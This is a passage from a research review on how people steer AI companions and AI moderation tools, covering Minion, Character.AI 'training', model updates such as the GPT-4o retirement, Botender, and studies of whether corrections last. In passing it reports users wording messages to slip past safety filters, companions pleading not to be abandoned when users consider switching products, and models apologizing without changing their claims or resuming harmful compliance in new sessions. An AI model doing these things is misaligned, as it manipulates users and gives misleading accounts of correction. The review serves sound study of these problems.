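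The last strategy comes from online roleplay, where players write "OOC", for "out of character", to speak as themselves. Participants used such notes, in brackets, to ask the companion to stop making discriminatory remarks and return to the story. Users can also write "Back to RP" to ask only for a return to the roleplay, or give a hint by writing the companion's reaction themselves. One participant objected to a remark and added in brackets that the companion looked confused but was beginning to realize its mistake. Fan and colleagues don't say how many participants used this strategy, though they name four people who used some form of it.

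When users wrote out-of-character notes in brackets, the model often apologized at once, also in brackets. One user complained that only the AI behind the character had apologized and that the character was as biased as before. That seems right, because the character's description still calls for a bigot and the chat has gained only a short, polite exchange in brackets.

### Minion, a tool that suggests replies

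Software could help users argue with companions. *Minion* (Fan, Su and colleagues, 2024) began with 146 complaints posted between January 2023 and August 2024, excluding quarrels that users had enjoyed as part of a story. It sorted the complaints by the value at stake. The largest group, with 37 posts, involved universalism, mostly discrimination or exclusion. Conformity had 25, including characters that treated illegal or non-consensual acts as normal, and power had 23, including contempt for people of lower status. Many people also disliked the apps' remedies, because filters deleted messages before users could answer them and forced resets erased history they cared about.

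The researchers then built Minion, a Chrome extension that works with the companion apps Character.AI and Talkie. When a user clicks its help button, Minion sends the character's description and the whole conversation to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which writes four possible replies, each using a different one of eight approaches.

| Approach | What the suggested reply does | Times chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Reason and preach | Explains why the remark was wrong | 198 |
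| Proposal | Suggests a specific compromise | 177 |
| Interests | Looks for a solution that suits both sides | 136 |
| Gentle persuasion | Says calmly that the remark hurt | 118 |
| Rights | Appeals to a rule or an agreement | 114 |
| Anger expression | Objects angrily and demands better treatment | 73 |
| Power | Makes a threat, such as divorce | 62 |
| Out of character | Steps outside the story to object | 41 |

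Twenty-two people used Minion for a week to resolve conflicts with 40 companion characters that the researchers had written from the complaints. Participants decided for themselves whether they had resolved a conflict. The guidelines were that the companion should change its behavior, apologize and show respect for the participant's values, and that the participant shouldn't have to give way. Participants judged that they had resolved 258 of the 274 conflicts, or 94%.

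Fan and colleagues rightly don't treat the 94% as a measure of how well Minion works. The study didn't compare Minion users with people arguing unaided or check whether the change lasted. Participants were also instructed to win, for example by getting a boyfriend character to accept a short skirt and apologize for his earlier comments. A model that gives way easily would produce a high figure even if the suggestions were poor.

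In ten of the 16 failures, the character wouldn't change, and five of those involved contempt for the poor. In three, the model began repeating the same phrases during an intense argument. In two, the platform blocked the companion's replies for breaking its rules, which interrupted the participant's attempt to correct it. In the last, a character admitted to cheating, and the participant saw no point in staying with him. Some of these characters had contempt written into their descriptions, so the participants were arguing against instructions they weren't supposed to edit.

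Participants also invented their own methods. One wrote "(six months later)" between messages to simulate the time a conservative parent might need to accept a gay child. Another told an unfaithful heir that they had evidence of all his crimes, and he became embarrassed and backed down. A third liked to threaten divorce, wait for the character to give in and then turn affectionate. These tricks change the character's behavior by changing the plot, but they don't give the model any general reason to treat poor or gay people better in the next story.

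The conversations also made some participants uneasy. One said she came across as manipulative, almost deliberately controlling the companion, which was nothing like how she behaved in real relationships. Another felt scared when a companion refused to yield. Most conflicts took some effort. They averaged 23.5 messages, counting both sides, with a maximum of 81, and users had to keep adjusting their tone and restating the same boundary. Minion relieved some of this. One participant said that similar arguments used to exhaust her and that a tool like this would have helped. Another began to copy Minion's phrases without meaning to, and joked that it felt like two AIs talking. Fan and colleagues worry that such tools could make it seem normal for users to repair a company's product.

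### "Training" a character on Character.AI

Most Character.AI users who adjust a character want it to stay in character and remember the plot, not to correct its prejudices. In *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied 22,374 posts written in the app's Reddit community between October 2022 and March 2025. They coded a sample by hand, then used a language model to label the rest. The most common demand, found in 23% of posts, was for the character to follow what was going on.

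Another 6% of posts were about what users call training the character. They don't mean changing its weights. They mean supplying text for the model to imitate, and their advice is mostly sound:

- Write a full description. One user aimed for the 500-character limit every time.
- Include sample dialogue. Another user got the best results this way.
- Write well yourself, because a character that receives only one-sentence messages will start to send them.
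- Edit a reply that is nearly right, so that the next one comes out closer.

One user's character kept losing track of the plot, so every four messages the user summarized the story and repeated that the character should not be nice yet.

The model's original training can still override users' corrections. One user, who was 5'5", specified that a character was 5'3" and shorter than them, but the character continued to tower over them, as romantic heroes do in many stories. Another user had to state in their own profile that they were a biological human with blood, bones and organs, because characters kept calling them an AI. Others settled for partial success, including a user who described a persona with an hourglass figure and a tummy and got only the hourglass figure.

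Users also have less control over a character that someone else wrote. If the creator had strong opinions about a video game character, for example, everyone who chats with that version gets those opinions, and a user who disagrees has to put up with them or find another version. The creator can also withdraw the character. One user wrote that they were sobbing because they had lost every story they had made with their favorite character when its creator deleted their own account. Some users also blamed the wider community. One thought that other people's "craziest fantasies" had trained the characters to be domineering, which is another version of the baby theory. Ma and colleagues record this belief but don't test it.

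### Companions on general-purpose chatbots

Some people form the same kind of attachment to ChatGPT or Claude, usually without planning to. Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Lovers*, interviewed 13 people with such companions, surveyed 43 and analyzed 41,867 posts and comments from the Reddit community r/MyBoyfriendIsAI. None of the 13 had set out to start a romance. Their relationships developed while they were getting help with job applications or writing stories.

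Lee and colleagues distinguish a companion's agency, its perceived capacity to act intentionally, from its autonomy, the freedom the platform allows it. The distinction helps explain whom people blame. When an update made a companion cold, participants tended to think the company was silencing it, as though the same companion were still there underneath. Nothing in the software corresponds to this hidden companion, because the update replaced the old weights. But users who believe their companion is trapped will try to free it.

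Participants disagreed about how much steering was acceptable. From the survey answers, the researchers suggest three types of user, though these are tentative because they come from 43 people. Some people told the companion directly how to behave. Others preferred indirect methods, or moved the companion to another platform when restrictions got in the way. The third group hardly steered at all. One interviewee in this group wanted her companion to define his own identity and hesitated to control him. This reluctance makes sense, since a partner who says only what the instructions require isn't very convincing, and several participants felt that a companion was more authentic when it disagreed with them or called them out. One of Minion's testers similarly wanted a companion that would follow guidance but not agree blindly.

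Even so, most of those interviewed worked hard to keep a companion stable. They kept records of its personality and their shared history in Google Docs or the note-taking app Obsidian, and trimmed them when they grew too long for the product's memory. They wrote custom instructions, sometimes asking the companion to draft them. Many also repeated phrases or private jokes, which they call anchor words, to bring back the companion's familiar manner. Nobody has tested this with companions, but it could work because a distinctive phrase is a strong cue for the style that went with it, provided that some record of that style is still in the context.

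They also worked around safety restrictions. One person wrote "glow" instead of "love" where "love" might trigger a canned response. Two added a note to their instructions saying they knew the relationship was a simulation. Another would not use jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat a model's rules, because doing so would feel like trying to hack her companion.

### When an update undoes the work

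All of these methods depend on weights that the company can replace at any time. Instructions and anchor phrases that a user tuned over several months for one model may produce a different character on the next.

Replika users saw updates change their companions before people used ChatGPT as a companion. *Understanding the Benefits and Challenges of Using Large Language Model-based Conversational Agents* (Ma, Mei and Su, 2023) draws on 120 posts and 2,917 comments from the app's Reddit community, where users called the problem "post-update blues". After an update, their companions became terse or forgetful, or seemed to have a different personality, for anything from a few hours to a couple of months. Users usually advised each other to keep talking as normal, voting replies up and down, until the companion's old behavior returned. Others "re-trained" the companion by going back over stories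 they had told each other.

Many users thought these remedies worked. But the user who recommended voting also said that companions seem to recover on their own in time, so the voting may have done nothing. The company might have adjusted the model after a troubled release, or the chat might have filled up with new text that suited the model better. Even a successful repair could be short-lived. One user had restored her companion by asking about their old stories and roleplay, and thought she had recovered everything, but the companion vanished again and she felt she was starting over.

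In February 2023, Replika removed erotic roleplay worldwide without warning, and users could not reverse the change by voting. The company was responding to Italy's data protection authority, which had ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Companions that used to flirt now answered "let's change the subject". Many users took this as a rejection by someone they loved, and moderators of the Replika community on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

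De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, measured the reaction in 12,793 Reddit posts from January and February. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the change to 141 afterwards, and positive posts rose from about 24 to 60. They found no similar shift in the same weeks of 2022 or around another Replika update that June, which makes coincidence unlikely. They also surveyed 101 users recruited from Replika's communities on Reddit, who on average felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, but less close than to a close family member. The sample isn't typical of the public, but it shows why an update could hurt these users so much.

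On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT with little warning. GPT-4o had a warm and spontaneous manner that suited companionship, though OpenAI had described it as overly flattering. Some people in Lee and colleagues' study said that GPT-5 had "lobotomized" or censored their companion. Others preferred it, including one who was glad that her companion was no longer mindlessly sycophantic. On r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, the tone of posts had been getting more positive each day before the release and began to get more negative afterward, but both trends were tiny and the tone changed little at the release itself. The analysis had no comparison community, so it can't rule out other causes for the slow decline.

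Updates have become a regular subject in this community. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) grouped 1,506 of its top-ranked posts into six themes, one of which was coping with updates and loss. *Technically Love* (Chang, Huh–Yoo and Razi, 2026) traced 3,383 Reddit posts about romance with AI from 2017 to 2025 and found that people talked less about intimacy over time and more about platforms' rules and technical problems.

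Many of Lee and colleagues' interviewees responded to GPT-5 by trying to continue with their companions on another model. They copied their records and instructions into Claude, Grok, Gemini, the French assistant Le Chat or a model on their own computer. One found that her companion said all the same things on Grok, perhaps a little less poetically. Another accepted that his would be a bit different. Of these options, only a model on the user's own computer can't be updated by anyone else. The companions often seemed to encourage the move, with replies that expressed panic or a fear of disappearing. The users had given the model long records of a devoted relationship, and a character in that story might well plead not to be abandoned. Such pleas are still an uncomfortable influence on someone deciding whether to stay with a product.

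### Protest as a means of steering

People who couldn't restore a companion through chat sometimes tried to do so through public protest. This is also a form of steering, and it can influence things that no setting can, such as which weights the company runs.

User protest worked fairly well on Replika. On March 24, 2023, seven weeks after removing erotic roleplay, the company let anyone who had signed up before February 1 return to their old version, with the feature restored. De Freitas and colleagues describe this as a response to the outcry. Newer users didn't get the option. The company had lost existing customers' goodwill by taking away something they had paid for, which gave those customers leverage that a person with a single complaint about one character doesn't have.

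The campaign to keep GPT-4o delayed its removal but didn't prevent it. Within days of the GPT-5 release, OpenAI made the old model available again to paying subscribers, and it stayed for about six months. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day, and it went ahead despite renewed protests. The company said the complaints had influenced the personality of later models and the controls it added for warmth and enthusiasm. But its decisions affecting companion users didn't become more predictable. In October 2025 it announced that ChatGPT would allow mature content for adults who verified their age, and by March 2026 it had abandoned the plan.

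In both cases the protesters were asking for something back. This is easier to demand than a correction, because thousands of people who would never agree on how a better version should behave can agree on restoring the old one. But a successful campaign also steers the product for other users, including those who found GPT-5 clearer and less flattering and would not have wanted the company to give up on it.

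## Making an AI moderator apply a community's norms

Volunteer moderators deliberately steer software for other people, whereas the people who campaigned for GPT-4o changed the product for strangers more or less by accident. On Reddit and the chat platform Discord, moderators run each community (a subreddit on Reddit, a server on Discord), write its rules and set up the tools that help enforce them. When they correct a tool, the correction applies to everyone in the community, including members who would have voted against it.

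A moderator has to get an AI tool to apply norms that thousands of people roughly share and that perhaps nobody has written down in full, whereas someone correcting an AI companion can stop when they are satisfied.

### AutoModerator and its word lists

Reddit's AutoModerator, the simplest of these tools, removes or reports any post or comment that matches rules written by moderators, often as lists of words and patterns. It doesn't use a language model. Jhaver, Birman and colleagues studied it in *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation* (2019) by working as Reddit moderators for more than a year and interviewing 16 moderators.

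MIT Technology Review's *Reddit’s automoderator is the future of the internet, and deeply imperfect* (2019) reported that AutoModerator saved moderators time and some strain on their mental health, but that people still had to clean up after it. According to the interviews summarized in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022), the tool made moderation more efficient but also changed the job and could create unnecessary work, and moderators needed a better way to check how well their keyword rules performed.

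Much of the cleanup is restoring comments that a rule wrongly removed. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from Reddit's moderation logs. In a subreddit that had banned discussion of transgender issues, AutoModerator removed a comment about education because the word "entrenched" contains "tren". Elsewhere it removed a joke about body fat because the writer called themselves a "europoor", a word on the racism list.

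These mistakes are at least easy to diagnose. The log entry for the first one included the matching letters, so any moderator who looked could see the fault and fix the pattern. But moderators who can read a rule may still not foresee everything it will catch, and few people who ban "tren" will think of "entrenched". *ModSandbox* (2023) addresses this with a tool that lets moderators try a rule on existing posts before they switch it on.

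Reviewing what the filter catches also takes time. Filtered items wait in a moderation queue alongside posts that users have reported. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Think about it like you're a firefighter*, surveyed 110 moderators of more than 400 subreddits about this queue. Most of them regularly had to leave the queue to read the surrounding conversation, the user's history or earlier decisions about the same item. In *The Effects of Machine-powered Content Moderation* (2022), which covers 156 subreddits, moderators did 20.2% more corrective work and 14.9% more supportive work with members after handing tasks to bots. This is evidence that volunteers don't do less when machines take over tasks, though some of the corrective work may have been cleaning up after the bots.

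Some communities change their rules to suit the tool. *Creating Group Rules with AI* (Nayak, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) mentions Reddit moderators who require captions on images because AutoModerator needs text to check.

### Giving the rules to a language model

A moderator can give a language model the rule "no personal attacks" in those words, without listing every insult. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, call this approach "policy-as-prompt". Some models are designed for it, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which takes a written policy and a post and returns a label with an explanation.

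An AutoModerator rule may be hard to read, but anyone who understands it can work out what it will do to a given comment. Anyone can read a rule written for a language model, but how the model applies it depends on billions of weights. A moderator can find out whether the model treats "you people never read the article" as a personal attack only by testing it, and a slightly different sentence may get a different answer. The model may also make up any explanation it gives.

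There is very little research on how moderators explain such a filter to themselves. Research on folk theories has focused more on people whose posts disappear. The closest work on moderators is *Collective Intelligence Online* (Abonizio, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026), a study of 26 moderators and 13 members in 13 communities by the consultancy ReD Associates and Google's Jigsaw unit. Many of the moderators were wary of AI. At a workshop, nine of them tested a prototype that scored comments against rules written in plain language, and they became less skeptical once they could change a rule and see the scores change. Abonizio and colleagues conclude that people can come to trust "black box" tools by using them. But the company that built the prototype also helped run the study, and greater trust doesn't show that the moderators understood the tool any better.

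Moderators can also lose trust in a model. When Lai and colleagues deployed one in a subreddit to report toxic comments, the moderators asked them to shut it down because it reported too many harmless ones. The researchers then tested a compromise called conditional delegation, in which a person chooses keywords and the model reports only comments that contain one of them and that it also judges toxic. In an experiment with 240 online workers, this made the model's reports more accurate than when it worked alone. The combination also beat keyword rules alone, but only when the model had been trained on comments from the same source. Most communities would have to use a model trained on different data, because nobody has trained one on their comments.

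Reddit is moving toward AI moderation, and some moderators are unhappy about it. Scott writes in the newsletter item *Reddit mods* that they complain the new Rules Hub enforces only two of their eight rules, and that they want to keep AutoModerator.

### Why a prompt may not be enough

Neumann and colleagues argue that even a well-written prompt cannot govern moderation by itself. Part of their case is technical. A community's prompt ranks below the model developer's instructions, so instructions the community doesn't control can override a rule that looks firm. Users can also word posts to fool the model, and a prompt can't guarantee that the model will apply a rule consistently. They therefore want communities to test how changes to a prompt affect the model's judgments before relying on the prompt.

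They also argue that better models wouldn't solve the problem, because moderation is partly how a community works out what its rules mean. Moderators discuss hard cases, hear appeals and revise the rules accordingly. If a model applies the rules, moderators get less of this practice and lose some of the knowledge it gave them. They may start to word the rules for the model instead of for members. They may also keep the prompt secret so that nobody can exploit it, but then members can't see the rules the model applies to them. Because a model can't be held accountable for its decisions, Neumann and colleagues would use it only to assist or supplement human judgment.

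Abonizio and colleagues found that, in practice, moderators in all 13 communities relaxed the written rules at certain times or in certain places. A Discord server about UFOs banned spam and personal attacks, but it had a channel for resolving conflicts where members called each other names for hours. Moderators stepped in there only for things like racist slurs and bullying. A subreddit that banned self-promotion allowed it on Fridays. A model given only the published rules would misjudge all of these exceptions.

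Moderators also used information from outside the comment itself. In one subreddit, a regular member wrote "snitches get stitches" during a heated argument. A senior moderator removed it without a warning because he or she had seen the phrase start fights before, even though the member clearly didn't mean to start one. In a community about gender and identity, moderators couldn't tell whether "I'm a real woman" was a statement of identity or a jab at trans women until they checked the writer's history and found activity in anti-trans communities. A prompt can tell a model to consider a phrase's past effects or a writer's history, but the product also has to give the model that information.

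Neumann and colleagues push the argument too far when they say that AI can only look backward. A model's training data is old, but moderators can add a norm to its prompt on the day they agree on it. AutoModerator has applied rules without human judgment for years, and moderators have kept revising its lists. The paper doesn't measure how much knowledge moderators lose when they delegate. Its case for human review is still good, and gets stronger the more often a model misapplies the community's norms.

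### How well models recognize what a community values

Moderators may also want a tool that picks out good contributions, for example to show newcomers what the community likes. Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *VASTU*, tested this with 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits, including r/AskHistorians, r/personalfinance and r/socialism. They used Reddit's votes to measure what each community valued, counting a comment as valued if its score was in the top 5% for its subreddit and as not valued if it was in the bottom 70%. Each subreddit's sample had equal numbers of both.

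The main measure was AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen valued comment above a randomly chosen one of the other kind. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Approach | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Ranking comments by how inoffensive they are | 0.45 |
| GPT-5-mini, best prompt using the comment alone | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o, given the community's description and the comment being answered | 0.62 |
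| Small language models trained on labeled comments | 0.64–0.65 |
| The same small models, also given the community's description and the comment being answered | 0.70–0.71 |
| ModernBERT, a text classifier, trained on all 15 communities together | 0.73 |
| ModernBERT, trained separately for each community | 0.74 |

With plain prompts, the large models missed more than 80% of the comments that communities valued. Goyal and colleagues read 150 of GPT-4o's mistakes and found that it had rejected short jokes as low effort, penalized swearing and failed to recognize gaming communities' in-jokes. It also approved of confident answers that were wrong or too crude for an expert community.

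The 80% figure probably exaggerates the problem. The basic prompt asked whether a comment was in the top 5%, but half of the test comments were, so a model that followed the prompt literally would answer no far too often. Prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning or supplied a framework of human values cut the misses by nearly 30 percentage points. The prompted models also gave only yes-or-no answers, which put them at a disadvantage against classifiers that gave probabilities. But the small trained models also gave yes-or-no answers and did better than GPT-4o, so training seems to have helped.

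Goyal and colleagues conclude that models need training on each particular community. Their figures only weakly support this, since training ModernBERT separately for each community raised its score by just 0.01. Most of the benefit came from training on Reddit votes, with or without separating them by community. Votes are also an imperfect guide to values, because early and visible comments collect more of them. The comments date from 2016 and 2017, and the prompted models are well behind the best available now, so the scores are better evidence of the task's difficulty than of what a current model could do. The test also doesn't measure how well a model finds comments that break the rules.

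### When moderators disagree with each other

A correct decision is hard to define if moderators can't agree. Alipour and colleagues examined five years of logs from 24 subreddits, containing about 4.3 million approvals and removals by 783 human moderators and 67 bots. They called a case disputed if at least two moderators, human or automated, had taken conflicting actions on it. Disputed cases accounted for 13.5% of all actions.

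Many of these disputes were people correcting bots. When a bot acted first in a dispute, it removed the comment 95% of the time, while humans who acted first approved it 69% of the time. Alipour and colleagues say that 87% of disputes began with a bot and ended with a human, but also that 54% involved only humans. These figures can't both describe the same set of disputes, so the 87% probably refers only to disputes that included a bot.

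Disputes between human moderators were more often about judgment. Trolling made up almost 10% of disputed cases with a usable recorded reason, but only 5% of undisputed ones. Harassment, hate speech and brigading, in which users of one subreddit descend on another, were also more common among the disputed cases. Formatting rules rarely caused disputes. Moderators who reversed another human's decision had, on average, been moderating for 51 days longer than the person they reversed. Alipour and colleagues take this to mean that experts were correcting less experienced moderators, but the gap is small, and senior moderators may simply have the standing to overrule others.

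The true rate of disagreement could be higher or lower than one in seven. The logs record a dispute only if a second moderator acts, so they miss every decision that a colleague would have disagreed with but never saw. But moderators sometimes remove a whole thread and later restore it, which can look like a dispute about each comment. The subreddits had all chosen to publish their logs, and most were political or controversial.

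To find out whether disputed comments are harder to judge from their text, Alipour and colleagues trained a model to predict the final decision and calculated for each comment:

PVI = log₂ P(final decision | comment) − log₂ P(final decision)

Pointwise V-information (PVI) measures how much a comment's text helps the model predict the moderation decision. Suppose approvals and removals are equally common, so that the second term is −1. If the model gives the actual decision a probability of 90% after reading the comment, the PVI is about +0.85. If it gives that decision only 20%, the PVI is about −1.32, and the text has misled the model. Comments that humans disagreed about scored lower than those on which humans had not disagreed. Comments on which humans disagreed with a bot scored higher, which makes sense if the bot had made an obvious mistake.

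Six language models then judged whether to approve or remove comments, given each subreddit's name, description and rules. They were scored on macro-F1, which balances false alarms against misses and would be about 0.5 for a coin toss. The best model, Llama 70B, scored 0.61 on cases that humans had handled without a dispute, 0.59 on disputes involving a bot and about 0.51 on disputes between humans. All six were small or older models, and they saw only the comment, not the whole thread that a moderator could read. Newer models with more context might well do better on the undisputed cases.

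When moderators disagree about a comment, their disagreement limits how often a model can match their decisions. Suppose that 60% of a subreddit's moderators would remove a comment and 40% would keep it. A model that removes it will match a randomly chosen moderator 60% of the time, and no model can do better without knowing which moderator will be on duty. If the subreddit wants consistency, its moderators first have to agree on what to remove.

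### Botender, step by step

*Botender* (Kuo, Seering and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that helps a Discord community have this argument before a bot goes live. Members define each of the bot's tasks in ordinary English, writing a trigger that describes when to act and an action that describes what to do. A language model checks each new message against the triggers, and if one fits, the bot replies according to the matching action.

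To change the bot, a member submits a proposal with a title, a short description and, usually, a first draft of the task. Botender announces the proposal in a Discord channel and opens a thread for discussion.

Botender then generates test cases. Each pairs an imaginary message in one of the server's channels with the reply the bot would give under the proposed task. Botender uses three sets of prompts to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to find different faults in the wording: phrases that are too vague, phrases that are too narrow, and instructions that could harm the community, for example by discouraging newcomers. For each fault, the model writes a message meant to expose it, gets the bot's reply and checks whether the reply shows the problem. Botender displays the five most provocative cases.

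Members vote each reply up or down, which saves the case. If they disagree, they can discuss it in the thread. Anyone taking part can edit the task, but must vote on at least one case before saving the edit. Botender reruns all the saved cases after every edit, as in software regression testing, so members can see whether fixing one reply has made another worse. By default, a proposal needs three votes in favor before a member can deploy it to the live bot.

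### Repairing a vague rule

Kuo and colleagues cite "inappropriate language" as a phrase that people and models can interpret differently. In an invented example that follows Botender's procedure, members of a gaming server propose a task with the trigger "when someone uses inappropriate language" and the action "ask them politely to stop". In the first test cases, the bot tells off a player who swears at a difficult boss and ignores a cruel message that contains no swear words. Members vote both responses down and rewrite the trigger as "when someone insults, threatens or uses a slur against another person".

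This version also flags insults between friends after a match. Members split their votes on that case, so they discuss it and decide to allow insults in the #matches channel.

| Test message | "Inappropriate language" | "Insults, threatens or uses a slur against another person" | The same, but insults allowed in #matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This boss is bullshit", in #general | Objects (wrong) | Silent (right) | Silent (right) |
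| "Nobody wants you here", in #general | Silent (wrong) | Objects (right) | Objects (right) |
| A member repeats a slur someone called them and asks for help | Objects (wrong) | Silent (right) | Silent (right) |
| "You're trash lol", in #matches | Silent (votes split) | Objects (votes split) | Silent (right) |
| "Quit the game, nobody would miss you", in #matches | Objects (right) | Objects (right) | Silent (wrong) |

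The exception for #matches makes the bot fail the last case, which it used to get right. Because Botender reruns saved cases, members would notice this before deployment and could limit the exception to jokes about how someone plays. Members learn from the test cases which distinctions they care about, including some they hadn't thought of when they wrote the rule. But no wording of the rule would let the bot tell whether two people trading insults are friends, because it receives only one message at a time and the channel it was posted in.

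### Five days on six servers

Kuo and colleagues first checked whether the provocative cases were useful. Ninety people compared them with ordinary test cases for the same instructions, without knowing which were which, and most thought the provocative set revealed more ways to improve the bot.

The researchers then installed Botender on six Discord servers for five days. The servers belonged to two groups of friends, an indie band's fans, a research lab, some gamers and a student club that organizes hackathons. The 31 participants made 137 proposals, saved 800 test cases and deployed 69 tasks. They said 59% of their edits responded to specific cases and 37% to general issues. On a scale of 1 to 7, they gave an average of 6.1 to the statement that the bot reflected their community's needs, norms and culture, and 5.5 to the statement that the test cases helped reveal differences of opinion.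 All but one wanted to keep using Botender.

The cases sometimes changed a group's decision. One group hesitated to approve a "gaslighting" bot after seeing that its replies dismissed people's feelings. Another was nervous about a task that mentioned religion, but agreed to deploy it after seeing that the test replies were inoffensive.

These results are encouraging, but the conditions were favorable. Each participant received $100 and had to create or edit at least one proposal a day, and each group had to deploy at least three tasks. Botender generated 95% of the saved cases, but that doesn't show how useful participants found them, because they had to vote on a case before saving an edit, and voting on a case saved it. The study had no comparison group using a simpler tool.

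Many of the tasks were also jokes, greetings or links, where a mistake does little harm. In one of the few moderation tasks, the trigger was "Detect angry or aggressive language" and the action was to talk like an old-time cowboy calming his horse. The bot couldn't block a message or remove anyone, and the study didn't measure whether behavior on any server improved.

At least one participant misunderstood Botender and expected the bot to learn from votes on test cases and change its replies. A vote only records an opinion, so someone still has to rewrite the task to change the replies. Kuo and colleagues suggest that a future version could propose new wording based on the votes, but they want members to keep the final say.

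### Who gets to steer

Botender requires three votes to change the bot, so one enthusiast can't change it alone, but three votes aren't a decision by the whole community. The six servers had 594 members in total, and only the 31 participants designed tasks. On the hackathon server, three people could change a bot that 429 members might encounter. The band's group had three participants, so a proposal needed all of their votes.

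People who run groups don't always want this much control. Nayak and colleagues asked 20 administrators of WhatsApp groups in India to write rules with Meta's AI assistant and react to mock-ups of AI moderation. Administrators of large, formal groups liked having help with rules they might have overlooked. Those who ran small groups of friends or relatives thought AI-written rules would be unnecessary or might even damage relationships. Many wanted members to have a say and objected to a system that consulted only the administrator.

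A vote by members can still fail if the person with the technical power to carry it out disagrees. This happened on a Discord server for gay gamers, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Exec Forces AI Chatbot on Gay Discord Community, Members Flee*. The members voted to confine a bot running Anthropic's Claude to its own channel. Jason Clinton, a moderator of the server and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, overrode them. But he told members that giving the bot access to every channel was a way of honoring the vote, and that critics were choosing the least charitable interpretation because they hated AI.

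The members who spoke to 404 Media did so anonymously and gave one side of a bitter argument. But even if the vote was ambiguous, an executive of the company that makes the bot shouldn't have decided what it meant. Better test cases wouldn't have helped, because the members objected to having the bot in their conversations at all. Discord lets only a server's administrators install a bot, so ordinary members could just argue, vote or leave. The members say so many people left or stopped posting that the once lively server is now nearly deserted.

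## Testing whether a correction lasts

A moderator who rewrites a task in Botender can rerun the saved cases and see what changed. Someone who has argued with an AI companion or assistant can usually judge the effect only from its next reply. That reply may well be an apology, which is weak evidence that anything has changed.

Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, collected 32,340 replies from 14 models to simulated users who challenged both correct and incorrect answers. The models apologized in 33% of the replies but kept the original claim in 59% of those. The published totals imply that replies without an apology kept the claim about 68% of the time, so replies with an apology were only slightly more likely to change it.

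When a model does change course, the change may last only for that conversation. Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026), in *The Domestic Unprotected Zone*, sent six AI systems 1,600 prompts each, asking for messages that justified digital abuse, such as tracking a partner. ChatGPT 5.2 complied with 142 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 54, counting replies that added a warning. The researchers then objected in the same conversation, and the models acknowledged the harm every time. But when the researchers sent the same prompts in new sessions later that day, ChatGPT complied again with 137 of the 142 and Claude with 52 of the 54. A week later, ChatGPT complied with 140 and Claude with all 54.

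These sessions had no memory feature, so the criticism could not have carried over. A short preamble before the request worked much better. It made European law the standard for judging the request and defined content supporting such abuse as harmful, and all six systems then refused almost everything. A user can get a similar advantage from custom instructions.

Even within one chat, a model's self-criticism may only partly correct the problem. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, a 2026 paper on models' internal activity, describes a test in which researchers took a conversation about chakras and added a final exchange where the model criticized its own earlier replies. The added exchange only partly reversed the internal changes that had built up during the conversation.

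### Two values and ten turns

In *Model vs. User* (October 2026), Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues tested whether steering lasts through a conversation with someone who may want the opposite. They used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of values, which arranges ten basic values in a circle with conflicting ones on opposite sides. The scenarios involved trade-offs between self-direction and security, and between universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) and power. They had no correct answer, because either side can be reasonable.

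Each trade-off had five scenarios. In one, the user wonders whether to leave a stable job for something more independent. In another, they have to decide whether to spend a limited budget on their own department or on a project that would help the whole organization.

The open models Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B played the assistant (the last number is the size in billions of weights), and Gemma 4 31B played the user. In some conversations neither side had instructions to favor a value, and in others only the user did. In the rest, the researchers also steered the assistant, using four methods, either the same way as the user or the opposite way.

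| Method | How it steers the assistant | Could an ordinary user do it? |
|---|---|---|
| System prompting | An instruction at the start favors one value | Roughly, with custom instructions |
| Adaptive system prompting | Another model grades each reply and adds a reminder if it has drifted, with firmer wording for larger drift | Roughly, by repeating the request |
| Contrastive activation addition | Software changes the model's internal activity as it writes | No, because it requires access to the model's internals |
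| Soft contrastive activation addition | The same, but with a smaller change when the activity already points the right way | No, for the same reason |

The last two methods work on activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of a model computes as it processes text. The researchers averaged the activations for texts expressing one value and subtracted the average for texts expressing the opposite value. This gave a vector a, which they added to the activations h during the conversation:

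h′ = h + αa

The number α sets the strength of the push. The soft version multiplies α by σ(−h·a), where σ again maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so the push weakens as h moves in the intended direction.

The researchers ran each of the 570 combinations of model, scenario, condition and method five times, for a total of 2,850 conversations. Each conversation lasted ten turns.

### Measuring a model's leaning

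To measure which value the assistant favored, Liscio and colleagues trained a probe, a simple formula that estimates something about a text from the model's activations. It multiplies the activations by a table of learned numbers W and adds learned constants b:

s = Wh + b

The result s contains ten scores, one for each of Schwartz's values. The probe learned from about 67,000 texts labeled with those values. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.84, depending on the model, where guessing would score 0.5. Among the four values in the experiment, the probe was least accurate on power, with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.78. A probe this accurate can reveal a trend over many conversations, but any single reading may be wrong.

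After each reply, the researchers subtracted the score for one value from the score for its opposite. They called this the relative alignment at turn t:

A_t = z_t(a) − z_t(b)

Here a and b are the two values, and z is the probe's score in standard deviations from its average on the training texts. Liscio and colleagues let a stand for the value that the model favored without steering, so a positive A_t means that it still leaned that way. They summarized a conversation of T turns with two numbers:

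Temporal effect = (A₁ + A₂ + … + A_T) / T

Net drift = A_T − A₁

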